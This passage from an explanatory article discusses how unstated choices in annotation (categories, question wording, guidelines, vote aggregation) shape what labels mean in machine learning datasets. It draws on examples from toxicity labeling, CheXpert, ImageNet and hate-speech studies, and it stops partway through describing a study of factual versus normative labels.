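# Implicit Operationalization Decisions in Human Data Labeling for Machine Learning

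## What it means to turn a concept into labels

Data labeling, or annotation, means attaching recorded judgments to examples so that a machine learning model can be trained or tested on them. The people who do this, called annotators, might mark a comment as "toxic", mark a scan as "malignant", or choose the better of two chatbot answers. None of these concepts comes with a procedure for recognising it, so someone has to supply one, usually called an operationalization. Much of it is left unstated and is set by the list of categories, the wording of a question, the screen, the annotator's own interpretation and the rule for combining votes. An implicit operationalization decision is a choice that fixes what a label means in practice but that nobody has stated, justified or recorded as an operationalization decision.

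In supervised learning, developers use labels both to train a model and to test it. They give the model many labeled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. They then run the model on examples kept out of training and count how often its outputs match the labels on those examples. If annotators marked every comment with a swear word as toxic, a model that merely detects swear words would get a perfect score, and the score would not reveal the problem. MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.864 HW2*, a course assignment on building datasets, uses film reviews to illustrate how different labels teach a model different things from the same text. A team that wants to capture "sentiment" can offer annotators "positive" and "negative", add "neutral", or drop the scale and ask about emotions such as boredom.

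### Constructs, reliability and validity

The vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. In the early 1950s, a committee of American psychologists' professional association set out to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the committee's main innovation, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is an attribute that we postulate in people and expect their test performance to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct that people say it captures. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. We can use the scores to predict sweating without interpreting the correlation. But claiming that the test measures "anxiety proneness" requires interpretation,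 because the test might be picking up academic ambition instead. To decide between the two, we need further evidence, such as whether friends rate high scorers as tense, or whether a threat to their money also makes high scorers sweat.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these ideas to computer science. They argued that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its operationalization as the same thing, and so overlook mismatches between them. Even measuring height requires decisions, such as whether to include hair or shoes. For someone who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. Once those decisions are made, repeated measurements with an unbiased ruler will average out to the true value. Heights reported on dating sites will not, because men overstate theirs more often than women and by more. Socioeconomic status is harder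 still, because it can't be measured directly. Income is a convenient proxy, but it ranks an artist with a large fortune and a small income too low.

Annotation fits the same scheme. When people label comments for toxicity, toxicity is the construct, and the dataset records a person's answer to a question about a comment. Operationalization is everything between the two, including the annotation guidelines (the written definitions, rules and examples) and the whole annotation instrument (everything the annotator sees and answers). The resulting labels become the "ground truth" once a team treats them as correct for training or testing.

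A measure's reliability and validity need separate checks. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result again under the same conditions. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of a New York teacher whose effectiveness a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that much, so the model was probably unreliable. Validity is whether the result is right. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which the table illustrates with invented examples of toxicity labels.

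| Aspect of validity | What it asks | A check on toxicity labels |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Someone skims a hundred "toxic" comments and finds most of them unpleasant |
| Content | Does the procedure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | The guidelines deal with slurs but forget polite contempt |
| Convergent | Do the results agree with other, already validated measures? | The labels match careful rulings by experienced moderators |
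| Discriminant | Do the results track some other construct? | The labels follow swearing, friendly swearing included |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts that the procedure did not use? | People abandon threads with many "toxic" comments |
| Hypothesis | Do the results bear out substantive expectations about the construct? | Threads about elections contain more "toxic" comments than threads about recipes |
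| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | A filter built on the labels hides posts by people describing abuse |

A set of labels can do well on some rows and badly on others. Jacobs and Wallach write that validity is "always a matter of degree" and has to be argued for with evidence.

### What makes a decision implicit

Under measurement theory, people should write down what they mean before they build anything. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) distinguish the loose "background concept", with all its meanings, from the "systematized concept", an explicit definition tied to things one can observe. The instrument and the measurements come after that definition. They argue that people in machine learning often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The instrument then still embodies a definition,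 but nobody has written it down. This can happen in at least three ways.

A team may never notice that it is choosing how to define a concept. Annotation software might show one comment at a time because that is how the template works. A team that labels toxicity with this template has decided to treat toxicity as a property of single comments and not of exchanges. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) found that teams treat some of the choices that shape annotation quality as defaults, and that published studies leave out many of these choices. The findings come from a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams.

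In other cases the team notices the decision and argues about it, but leaves no record. One of those interviewees wanted crowdworkers to judge how clear websites' terms of service were. Stripping the web formatting would remove bold type and font sizes, which help make a document clear, but leaving the code in would make the text hard to read. Either choice helps settle what "clear" means in the finished dataset, yet Harvey and colleagues report that published studies rarely discuss such preprocessing. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found similar awareness among fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who were choosing what outcome a model should predict from existing data, a task related to annotation. They weighed validity against simplicity, predictability, portability and cost, and would swap one outcome for another if the original proved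 too hard to predict. They often acknowledged that the result was imperfect, but a reader who sees only the final variable can't tell what it replaced.

The remaining option is to let annotators interpret the concept themselves. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both define a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding. Two workers could disagree about whether a true generalization about a social group is a stereotype, and both would be following their instructions. Asking annotators for their own views is fine if the designers do it deliberately and disclose it. It becomes a problem when they present the answers as labels for one shared concept that no one defined precisely.

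### One comment, two labels

Take "toxic comment" as the construct, and suppose a team wants a yes or no for each comment. Here are two questions it might reasonably put to annotators:

- Is this comment so rude or unreasonable that it would be likely to make you leave the discussion?
- Does this comment attack a person?

Suppose someone writes on the discussion page of a volunteer-written encyclopedia article, "This article is garbage from start to finish, and so is every source in it." An annotator who imagines having spent a weekend on that article may well answer yes to the question about leaving. The same annotator should answer no to the question about attacks, because the comment targets a text, not a person. The comment is then labeled toxic in one dataset and not toxic in the other, though neither answer is a mistake.

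Whether a comment attacks a person and whether it would make readers leave the discussion are different questions. Neither is a stricter version of the other, so a team can't convert between them by moving a threshold. For example, "I say this kindly, but you have never understood this subject and I doubt you can" attacks a person, but many readers would not leave because of it.

Both have real counterparts. Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, took the leaving approach. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The attack question was used in a dataset that Perspective API also lists, which has 100,000 Wikipedia comments and ten annotations for each, recording whether the annotator saw a personal attack. The leaving approach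 also contains a smaller shift in wording: the written definition concerns whether "someone" would leave, while presentation slides hosted by Data Council ask whether "you" would. Annotators answering the slides' question report their own reaction rather than predict other people's, so a thick-skinned annotator could honestly answer no to that question and yes to one based on the written definition.

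### Why agreement does not show validity

The commonest check on labels is inter-annotator agreement, that is, how often different annotators give the same label to the same item. Raw agreement flatters annotators when one label is much more common than the other, because they will then often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

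Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comments, each call 90 of them "not toxic", and agree on 90. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "not toxic" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both "toxic" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This is much less impressive than 90% because most of the agreement is on comments that both called "not toxic". They both chose "toxic" for just 5 comments and split on 10, so they agree on only a third of the 15 comments that either called toxic. If each had called half the comments toxic, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

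Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures of agreement and find no settled threshold for a good score.

Even a high agreement statistic cannot show that the labels are valid. A hundred annotators might all agree that the encyclopedia comment attacks no person, and similar agreement across the dataset would give a kappa near 1. But if the team wanted to know which comments drive volunteers away, the labels would be a highly reliable measure of something else. Annotators who misread the guidelines in the same way will also agree with each other.

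Pursuing agreement between coders can make labels less valid. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotyping, such as remarks that sexualize a woman. Lawyers interrupt each other, and the coders could not tell whether to count a broken-up exchange once or three times. The team chose longer units of text because that would raise agreement. As a result, a remark made three times within one unit counted only once, although the interviewee pointed out that a remark has more impact on listeners when they hear it repeatedly. Most of the managers in the study knew that high agreement does not guarantee correct labels, but they aimed for it anyway, partly because third parties expect to see it.

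Low agreement is ambiguous in its own way. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research to separate its causes. In their notation, the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, $\beta_j$ is the error caused by the item's difficulty or ambiguity, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's stable leanings, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is the effect of passing circumstances such as fatigue. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all these sources of variation in a dataset where annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Kappa does not separate them. Separating $\sigma$ from $\rho$ requires having the same annotator label the same item twice, which few researchers do. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 computational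 linguistics papers in which 56 reported such a check.

The equation assumes that each item has one true label for everybody. Chew and colleagues also develop a version in which the truth can differ between annotators, and a way to test which version suits a given task better. The wording of the two toxicity questions already partly indicates which version suits each. The true answer to whether a comment would make *you* leave depends on who is asked, while the question of whether it attacks a person comes closer to having one true answer for everybody.

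### Is every ground truth a construction?

The term "ground truth" has been used in remote sensing since the 1960s, where one definition is information measured directly on the ground rather than interpreted from an image taken from afar. In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) hold the general view in its strongest form, that no ground truth in machine learning is simply given in this way. People choose what to observe, with which equipment, under which labels and on whose authority, and other choices would have produced a different ground truth. Högberg and colleagues therefore use the term in the plural, and their examples range from edible mushrooms to the surface of Mars.

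Some of these choices outlast their reasons by decades. The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shrank its images to 28 by 28 pixels in the 1990s because computers were weak, and classifiers trained on MNIST still need input of that size. Others do damage because users don't know about them. Högberg and colleagues cite work in which undocumented processing of public MRI data had made the task artificially easy, and performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans. They propose the term "situated reliability" for the idea that a dataset, and any model built on it, can be trusted only in certain contexts, which its makers should spell out.

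They answer four objections, some more convincingly than others. The first is that datasets are simply the best available representations of natural facts. They reply that different steps would have led to a different ground truth, which is true, but an objector can accept this and still hold that one of the alternatives represents the facts best. The second is that an expert works as an oracle or a neutral sensor. They reply that medical experts disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings. This shows that experts are fallible, but not that there is no right answer. If two radiologists disagree over whether a growth is malignant, one of them is wrong, and a biopsy may show which. Their reply to the third objection, that more data will solve the problem, is stronger. They concede that more data may improve a model across contexts, but the choices remain. A million more answers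 about personal attacks, for example, would not show who leaves. The fourth objection is that documenting all this is too much work. They answer that the work is necessary and suggest weighing it against the consequences of deploying badly fitting models, though they do not estimate either.

The argument shows that every ground truth depends on choices. The paper's title adds that a ground truth is "not an Objective Truth". If that means nothing in the world can make one set of labels better than another, the argument does not establish it. Högberg and colleagues don't appear to want that conclusion, since they write of "possibly better" choices and of making ground truths sharper.

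Cronbach and Meehl had already described how one measure can prove better than another when no perfect standard exists. People first judged temperature by touch, and the only initial reason to trust the mercury thermometer, a human construction, was that it roughly matched what they felt. It became the better measure because observers agreed more closely about its readings than about what they felt, it gave nearly constant melting points for the same material, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why the mercury rose.

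A site can use evidence to rank toxicity labels in a similar way, though on a smaller scale, once it has decided what the labels are for. If it wants to stop losing newcomers, it can collect labels under both questions and see which set better predicts who stops posting. If it wants to enforce a rule against personal attacks, it would need a different comparison, and might well find that the other set is better.

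The analogy is limited because toxicity has no kinetic theory behind it, and people disagree about what the word should cover. Jacobs and Wallach, whose main case is fairness, call constructs like this "essentially contested" and argue that disputes over which understanding to adopt are disputes about values. Measurement can't settle those disputes, but a team can say which understanding it picked. Replacing an old standard with a new one can also go wrong. Cronbach and Meehl's other example is the intelligence test, which won acceptance because it agreed with teachers' judgments. By 1955, they wrote, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would trust the score. Without evidence like the constant melting points, such confidence in a measure may only reflect familiarity with it.

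### Where the meaning gets fixed

Harvey and colleagues map annotation choices from the selection of data through to the final adjudication, including how to train and pay annotators. The following points bear most directly on what a label ends up meaning:

1. The categories. "Toxic" may stand alone or beside "insult" and "threat", and there may or may not be anything between toxic and not toxic.
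2. The question. It can ask about leaving or about attacks, and about "you" or "someone".
3. The layout, order and answer options. Annotators may see the comment alone or within its thread, after a run of vile comments or a run of mild ones, with or without a "can't tell" button.
4. Unclear cases. When a comment quotes a slur in order to condemn it, the annotator may guess, or ask a manager, who may then make a rule halfway through the project.
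5. The combination of votes. If six annotators out of ten say "toxic", the team can record "toxic", or 0.6, or all ten answers, as supporters of an approach called perspectivism would prefer.
6. The word "better". When annotators compare two responses from a language model, every choice above comes up again, for a construct that is vaguer than toxicity.

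## Choosing the categories

Before annotation starts, someone decides which answers annotators can give. Annotators can't record a distinction that the list of answers leaves out, so a model can't learn it from their labels. If the list contains only "toxic" and "not toxic", for example, a death threat and a sneer get the same label. Adding "threat" and "insult" separates them, but then the team has to decide whether one comment can be both. If annotators can choose only one label, an insulting threat will be counted as a threat or an insult, but not both. The team must also decide whether to offer "unsure" or "other", and how to handle those answers when training a model that requires yes-or-no labels.

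### Merging categories

A widely used benchmark dataset is used to train and test models that predict whether a mushroom is edible or poisonous from its physical characteristics. Its labels come from a field guide to North American mushrooms. Högberg and colleagues recount that the edibility of some mushrooms was unknown, and that the dataset labels these "poisonous" without recording which ones they were.

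Merging mushrooms of unknown edibility into the "poisonous" class is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, because wrongly trusting a mushroom is much worse than wrongly avoiding one. But "poisonous" now means "not known to be edible". A researcher who wants to learn which features go with poison is training partly on mushrooms that may be harmless, and if a model correctly classifies one of these as harmless, that counts as an error in testing. Högberg and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many papers would have reached different conclusions with all three classes. Failing to keep the original labels did more damage than the merger, because users could no longer merge the classes differently or leave them separate.

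Another of their cases is a model that classifies terrain in satellite images of Mars. It scored 74% with 14 terrain types and 92% when the same pixels were grouped into 5 broader classes. The score measures how far the predicted areas overlap with the areas people marked by hand, but a simple count of right answers shows why merging helps. Suppose a model labels 100 patches of ground and gets 74 right, and 18 of its 26 errors confuse two types that belong to the same broad class. Merging the types turns those 18 errors into right answers and raises the score to 92% without any change to the model, and merging all the types into a single class would raise it to 100%.

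So mission planners can't use the higher score to decide which set of classes suits a rover landing. The 5 classes separate large sand ripples from small ones, which is useful because a rover could probably cross the small ones. But they group all bedrock together, although some is far more rugged than the rest. The 5 classes may be enough for planners who only need to avoid large ripples, while planners choosing between two rocky sites would want the finer classes, even with more errors.

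### What becomes of "uncertain"

An "uncertain" category postpones a decision, because someone still has to choose how to treat that label in training. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) measured how much that choice matters. The dataset contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Radiologists had already written reports on the X-rays, and the team built a program that searched each report for 14 observations, such as pneumonia or a fracture. An X-ray could be positive for several of these. The program labeled each observation "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", or left it blank if the report did not mention it.

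Counting blanks as negatives is another small implicit decision. In the published counts for the training set, the positive, negative and uncertain cases of each disease add up to the whole set, so the negatives must include X-rays whose reports never mentioned the disease as well as those whose reports ruled it out. This may usually be right, since radiologists often leave out what they don't see, but a report that doesn't mention a disease is different evidence from one that rules it out.

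Uncertain labels were common. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material replaces the air in part of a lung, 12.78% of cases were uncertain and only 6.78% positive. Irvin and colleagues tried five ways of handling these labels. The first three were to ignore them, count them as negative, and count them as positive. In the fourth, they trained a model without the uncertain labels, replaced each one with that model's estimated probability of disease, and trained again. In the fifth, they kept "uncertain" as a third class for the model to predict.

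They then compared the resulting models on 200 patients whose X-rays three radiologists had labeled directly. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

| Treatment of "uncertain" | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Consolidation | Edema (fluid in the lungs) | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) |
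|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Replaced by a model's estimate | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

No way of handling uncertain cases was best for every disease. Counting them as positive gave the best result for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation. The comparison used only 200 patients, so many of the differences could be due to chance. Irvin and colleagues tested the best method against the worst for each disease and found a significant difference only for atelectasis (0.858 against 0.811) and cardiomegaly (0.854 against 0.828). They write that counting uncertain cases as negative worked best for consolidation, but three other methods scored slightly higher in their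 own results.

Their explanation is that "uncertain" covered several different things. A radiologist who writes "possible atelectasis" probably means that it is the most likely finding. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why counting these cases as positive works well. "Heart size is stable" compares the heart with an earlier X-ray and leaves open whether it was enlarged to begin with. Radiologists also often write that a finding may be "atelectasis versus consolidation". The program marked both as uncertain, but radiologists who reviewed the images often decided that it was atelectasis and not consolidation.

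The radiologists who labeled the 200 test patients had a better set of options. They could choose "uncertain likely", which the team counted as positive, or "uncertain unlikely", which it counted as negative. Their judgment of each image therefore determined how an uncertain case was counted, whereas in the training data the same rule was applied to every uncertain case of a given disease.

"Ignoring" an uncertain label can mean two things. Irvin and colleagues left out only the uncertain label and kept the X-ray's other labels. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025), a later study of the same dataset, describes the method as leaving out every record with an uncertain label for any disease. Under that description, an X-ray with a definite pleural effusion and a possible edema would not be used to train the model on effusions.

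### Categories for people

Radiologists could look for further evidence of a collapsed lung, but it is unclear what evidence in a photograph could settle a label for race. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, draw on research by Miceli, Posada and Yang to describe how annotation companies label race. The companies give workers a fixed list, such as "White", "Hispanic", "African American", "Asian", "Indian" and "Ambiguous", and tell them to sort the people in a client's photographs into these categories.

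Whoever wrote that list had already made several contestable decisions. Many people are both Hispanic and white, but an annotator who can give only one answer has to choose between them. "African American" does not clearly cover a Black man from Paris. "Indian" is separate from "Asian". "Ambiguous" could describe either a blurred photograph or a person whose looks fit two categories. Engelmann and Nissenbaum write that workers who receive no definition of race rely on their own background and experience, and often disagree. Companies respond by monitoring consistency and retraining workers, which may raise agreement without making the labels more valid.

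ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images that shaped modern computer vision, had a much longer list. Its makers took 21,841 categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. They searched the web for pictures of each and paid crowdworkers to confirm the matches. Because they set out to illustrate every noun, they also collected pictures for categories that a photograph can't show. A search for "Bahamian" returns distinctive pictures, such as those of people in traditional costume, so a model trained on them learns to recognise the costume.

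Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), a team that included some of ImageNet's creators, later audited its 2,832 categories for people in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. They first asked twelve graduate students to flag unsafe category names, which included both slurs and words that could offend when applied to the wrong person, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". The students flagged 1,593 names. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that 438 of these counted as offensive in any context and 1,155 as sensitive. Crowdworkers then rated from 1 to 5 how easily each remaining name brought an image to mind. The team treated an average of 4 as the minimum for training a model, which excluded "bookworm" (3.77) and kept "cashier" (4.20).

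| Result of the audit | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but too hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The 2021 version of ImageNet leaves out the first two groups, a total of 2,674 categories. ImageNet (2021) announced the number as 2,702, but the audit's figure of 2,674 matches the drop in the dataset's total from 21,841 categories to 19,167.

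The ratings were an imperfect test of what a photograph can show. Workers gave "daughter" the maximum of 5.0, presumably because many of them could picture one, but nothing in a photograph of a woman shows that she is a daughter. They gave "cotter", a Scottish peasant, only 1.70, compared with 3.36 for "peasant", probably because few of them knew the word. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They used ease of imagining as a proxy for visibility because psychologists had an established way to measure it. The ratings had weak discriminant validity (see the previous section) because they also reflected the workers' family lives and vocabulary.

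In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found that the 158 remaining categories included "friend" and "stranger", which no one can identify without knowing who is a friend of whom. They also object that the audit doesn't specify for whom a category is "safe". The students had a working definition, but they applied it to the categories' names, not their pictures. For example, "sleeper" is a harmless word, but the category contains candid photographs of people asleep on trains and in bed. Deleting a category also didn't always delete its pictures, because many had a second label. Luccioni and Crawford counted 25,593 images from removed categories still in the dataset under another label, including pictures from "cover girl" that now appear under "G-string".

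They conclude more broadly that assigning identities to people from photographs is a mistake, whichever list of categories is used. This is convincing for "stranger" and "daughter", but less so for "gymnast" if the label only means that someone in the picture is doing gymnastics. Yang and colleagues themselves wonder whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball", which would describe what is visible rather than who the person is.

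A model's accuracy is a poor guide to choosing categories here, as it was in the Mars example. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories. It got 63.8% right on those that people found easy to picture and 53.0% on the others, but there were exceptions. It reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed ancient artefacts. It reached only 40% on "bridegroom", mainly because WordNet has two nearly identical entries for the word and the classifier mixed them up.

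### Coarse or fine

The main arguments for a short, fixed list are practical. Annotators can learn it quickly and have fewer ways to disagree. The labels are also easy to use, since a moderator who must either delete a comment or leave it up has little use for nine degrees of toxicity. Keeping the list fixed keeps labels from the first week comparable with those from the last.

Coarse categories can be reasonable when labels are needed only for approximate totals. To find out whom ImageNet's pictures represent, Yang and colleagues had crowdworkers record the apparent gender, skin color and age of the people in them. They reduced an established six-group scale of skin color to "Light", "Medium" and "Dark", and took their age bands from US anti-discrimination law. They wanted approximate totals for each category so that users could rebalance the pictures, and they decided not to release the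 labels of individual images. Three shades may well be enough for that purpose. But their gender categories were "Male", "Female" and "Unsure", and they meant "Unsure" to cover both unclear pictures and people with diverse gender expression. The totals therefore can't show how well the dataset represents people with diverse gender expression, which is one possible use of such a count.

The best argument against coarse labels is that a team can merge fine categories later but can't split coarse ones without relabeling the items. Irvin and colleagues kept "uncertain" as a separate label, so they could compare five ways of treating it, and they published the label so that others could do the same. The mushroom labels alone don't allow that comparison. This is a reason to store the original answers and to collect somewhat more detail than the first use requires, provided that annotators can apply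 the extra distinctions.

Sometimes a team learns only by trying that annotators can't apply its categories. The dissertation *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) introduces AUTALIC, a dataset of Reddit sentences labeled for ableism toward autistic people, and examines why annotators disagree about such language. The labeling scheme changed over several rounds because the task was difficult. A preliminary study of how consistently annotators repeated their own labels also showed this difficulty. In the fourth round, annotators also tried answering a series of questions about each sentence, and an algorithm calculated the score from their answers. They then met to discuss the task and simplified the categories further themselves.

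Rizvi converted all the labels to "ableist" or "not ableist" to compare agreement across schemes with different numbers of categories. This removes the distinctions that the finer schemes recorded, so two annotators who both called a sentence ableist, but to different degrees, count as agreeing. The comparison can show whether a finer scale helps or hinders people in making the yes-or-no judgment, but finding out whether the degrees were worth collecting would require measuring agreement on the degrees themselves.

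## How the question put to annotators changes the label

A team that has fixed its categories at "hateful" and "not hateful" still has to decide what to ask annotators. It can ask whether they personally find a post hateful, whether the post meets a written definition, or whether it breaks a site's rules. People's answers differ depending on which question they are asked, though many teams would accept any of the three as a way of collecting the same label.

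### Personal views and written guidelines

People disagree about what counts as hate speech, and a team labeling it can either record the disagreement or try to suppress it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these approaches descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, the team asks for annotators' own views and treats the labels as answers to a survey. In prescriptive annotation, it chooses one view, writes it into the guidelines and asks annotators to apply it whether or not they share it. A researcher who wants to know which posts different groups find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

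Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they object to datasets whose makers never chose between them. Of the 11 datasets of abusive language they reviewed, two did not clearly fit either approach. Annotators for one of these used 11 criteria for hate speech, but several called for a personal opinion, such as whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag. Labels like these neither reflect one policy consistently nor show clearly what different people believe.

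The team randomly divided 60 UK crowdworkers into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Group | What annotators read | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
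| Control | The question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Without the control group, it would be hard to tell what raised agreement, since annotators might have agreed more only because "Does this post meet the criteria" sounds more objective than "do you personally feel". The control group also answered the question about criteria, but their one-sentence definition said only that a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or targets members for belonging to one. They agreed with each other no more than the people giving personal opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets their members disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that the control annotators fell back on their own views. They had little choice, since the definition does not specify what "abusive" covers. Labels collected with a definition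 of this kind may therefore reflect annotators' opinions, even if the dataset looks prescriptive.

The prescriptive and control groups differed in more than the detailed guidelines. In the published prompts, the prescriptive group also read that the team wanted objective judgments and that they should disregard their own feelings, while the control group did not. The guidelines probably account for most of the difference in labels, because an instruction to be objective doesn't tell annotators what counts as abuse. Separating the two effects would have required a fourth group.

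The team also chose unusually hard tweets, taking from an existing dataset only those on which the original three annotators had split two to one. It put ten men and ten women in each group, expecting this to produce more disagreement. A kappa of 0.20 therefore overstates how much people disagree about tweets in general. The 0.78 is more impressive, though, because the guidelines produced agreement on tweets that had already divided annotators.

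Like any agreement statistic, that figure measures consistency, not correctness. Suppose one company's guidelines count a slur as hate speech even when members of the targeted group use it among themselves, and another company's guidelines exempt that use. Twenty annotators could reach a kappa of 0.78 under either set of guidelines, even though the two sets would lead them to give opposite labels to the same tweets. The experiment included no independent standard for judging which labels were better. Readers of a prescriptive dataset can inspect and dispute its guidelines, but they usually can't check how annotators applied them to a particular post, because annotators rarely record which guideline they relied on, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out.

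A low kappa also doesn't mean that descriptive labels are bad. If the team wanted to know how much opinions differ, the kappa of 0.20 is part of the answer, although it also reflects any careless mistakes.

Detailed guidelines also take more time. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), two annotators who labeled toxic language without criteria needed 4 and 4.5 hours, while two who worked with criteria needed 12 and 13, including five hours of training each. The trained annotators rated their confidence at 4.5 and 4 out of 5, compared with 2 and 3 for the others. One trained annotator explained that a phrase counted as aggressive as long as some people saw it that way. This policy is debatable, and the confidence the annotator gained from training doesn't show that it is right. The comparison illustrates the added time, but four people are too few to estimate it.

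### What a short definition can change

Showing annotators a definition can change their labels without improving their agreement. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. Twenty-five saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Agreement was poor in both groups, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.18 to 0.29 (like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance). But people who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% among those who did not. The group that saw the definition also called slightly fewer tweets hate speech (32.6% against 40.3%), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

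Ross and colleagues conclude that participants partly brought their own opinions into line with the definition. A simpler explanation is that the wording of the question about hate speech in effect gave participants the answer to the next question, about banning. The "definition" was a list of things that Twitter's users may not do, so anyone who thought a tweet met it had just read that Twitter prohibits such tweets. Those participants gave the same answer to both questions in 482 of 500 cases.

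A much larger experiment varied what definitions covered and how long they were separately. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, the team wrote three definitions based on different concepts in the research literature, each in a short and a long version. The same 300 articles received an average rating of 3.77 when "linguistic bias" meant loaded word choice, 3.40 when it meant grammar that obscures who did what, and 2.97 when it meant demeaning labels for people. The longer versions made a detectable difference only for linguistic bias, where the difference was 0.26 points.

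This result is compatible with the large effect of detailed guidelines on the 200 tweets, because the two teams added different things. Wessel and colleagues' long definitions explained the same idea at greater length, with more examples, but deliberately left out rulings on borderline cases, so they gave annotators nothing new to decide with. Agreement among people who read the same definition stayed low, with an alpha of 0.39 overall and only 0.11 for gender bias. The question may have contributed, because participants rated their agreement with a statement that began "In my opinion" while reading a definition that someone else had chosen. Röttger and colleagues warn against mixing descriptive and prescriptive annotation in this way.

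### Seeing a feature and finding a violation

Asking annotators about a statement's features instead of asking for a verdict can reduce the role of opinion. *Discipline and Label* (2024) contrasts asking whether a statement is hate speech "in your opinion" with asking whether it contains listed features, such as insulting language or a named social group. A program can then label the statement a violation if the features are present. This division of labour seems harmless because annotators appear to supply only facts.

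Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether inferring rule violations from factual labels gives the same result as asking people directly. Factual labels record whether a feature is present, and normative labels record whether a rule is broken. (The paper calls factual labels "descriptive", but Röttger and colleagues use that word differently.) The team invented four rules: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule listed three features, any one of which was enough for a violation.

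The study used 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule. In the factual condition, 20 people per item said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. In the normative condition, another 20 read the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then marked which features justified their answer. This gave 40,000 judgments per condition for each rule.

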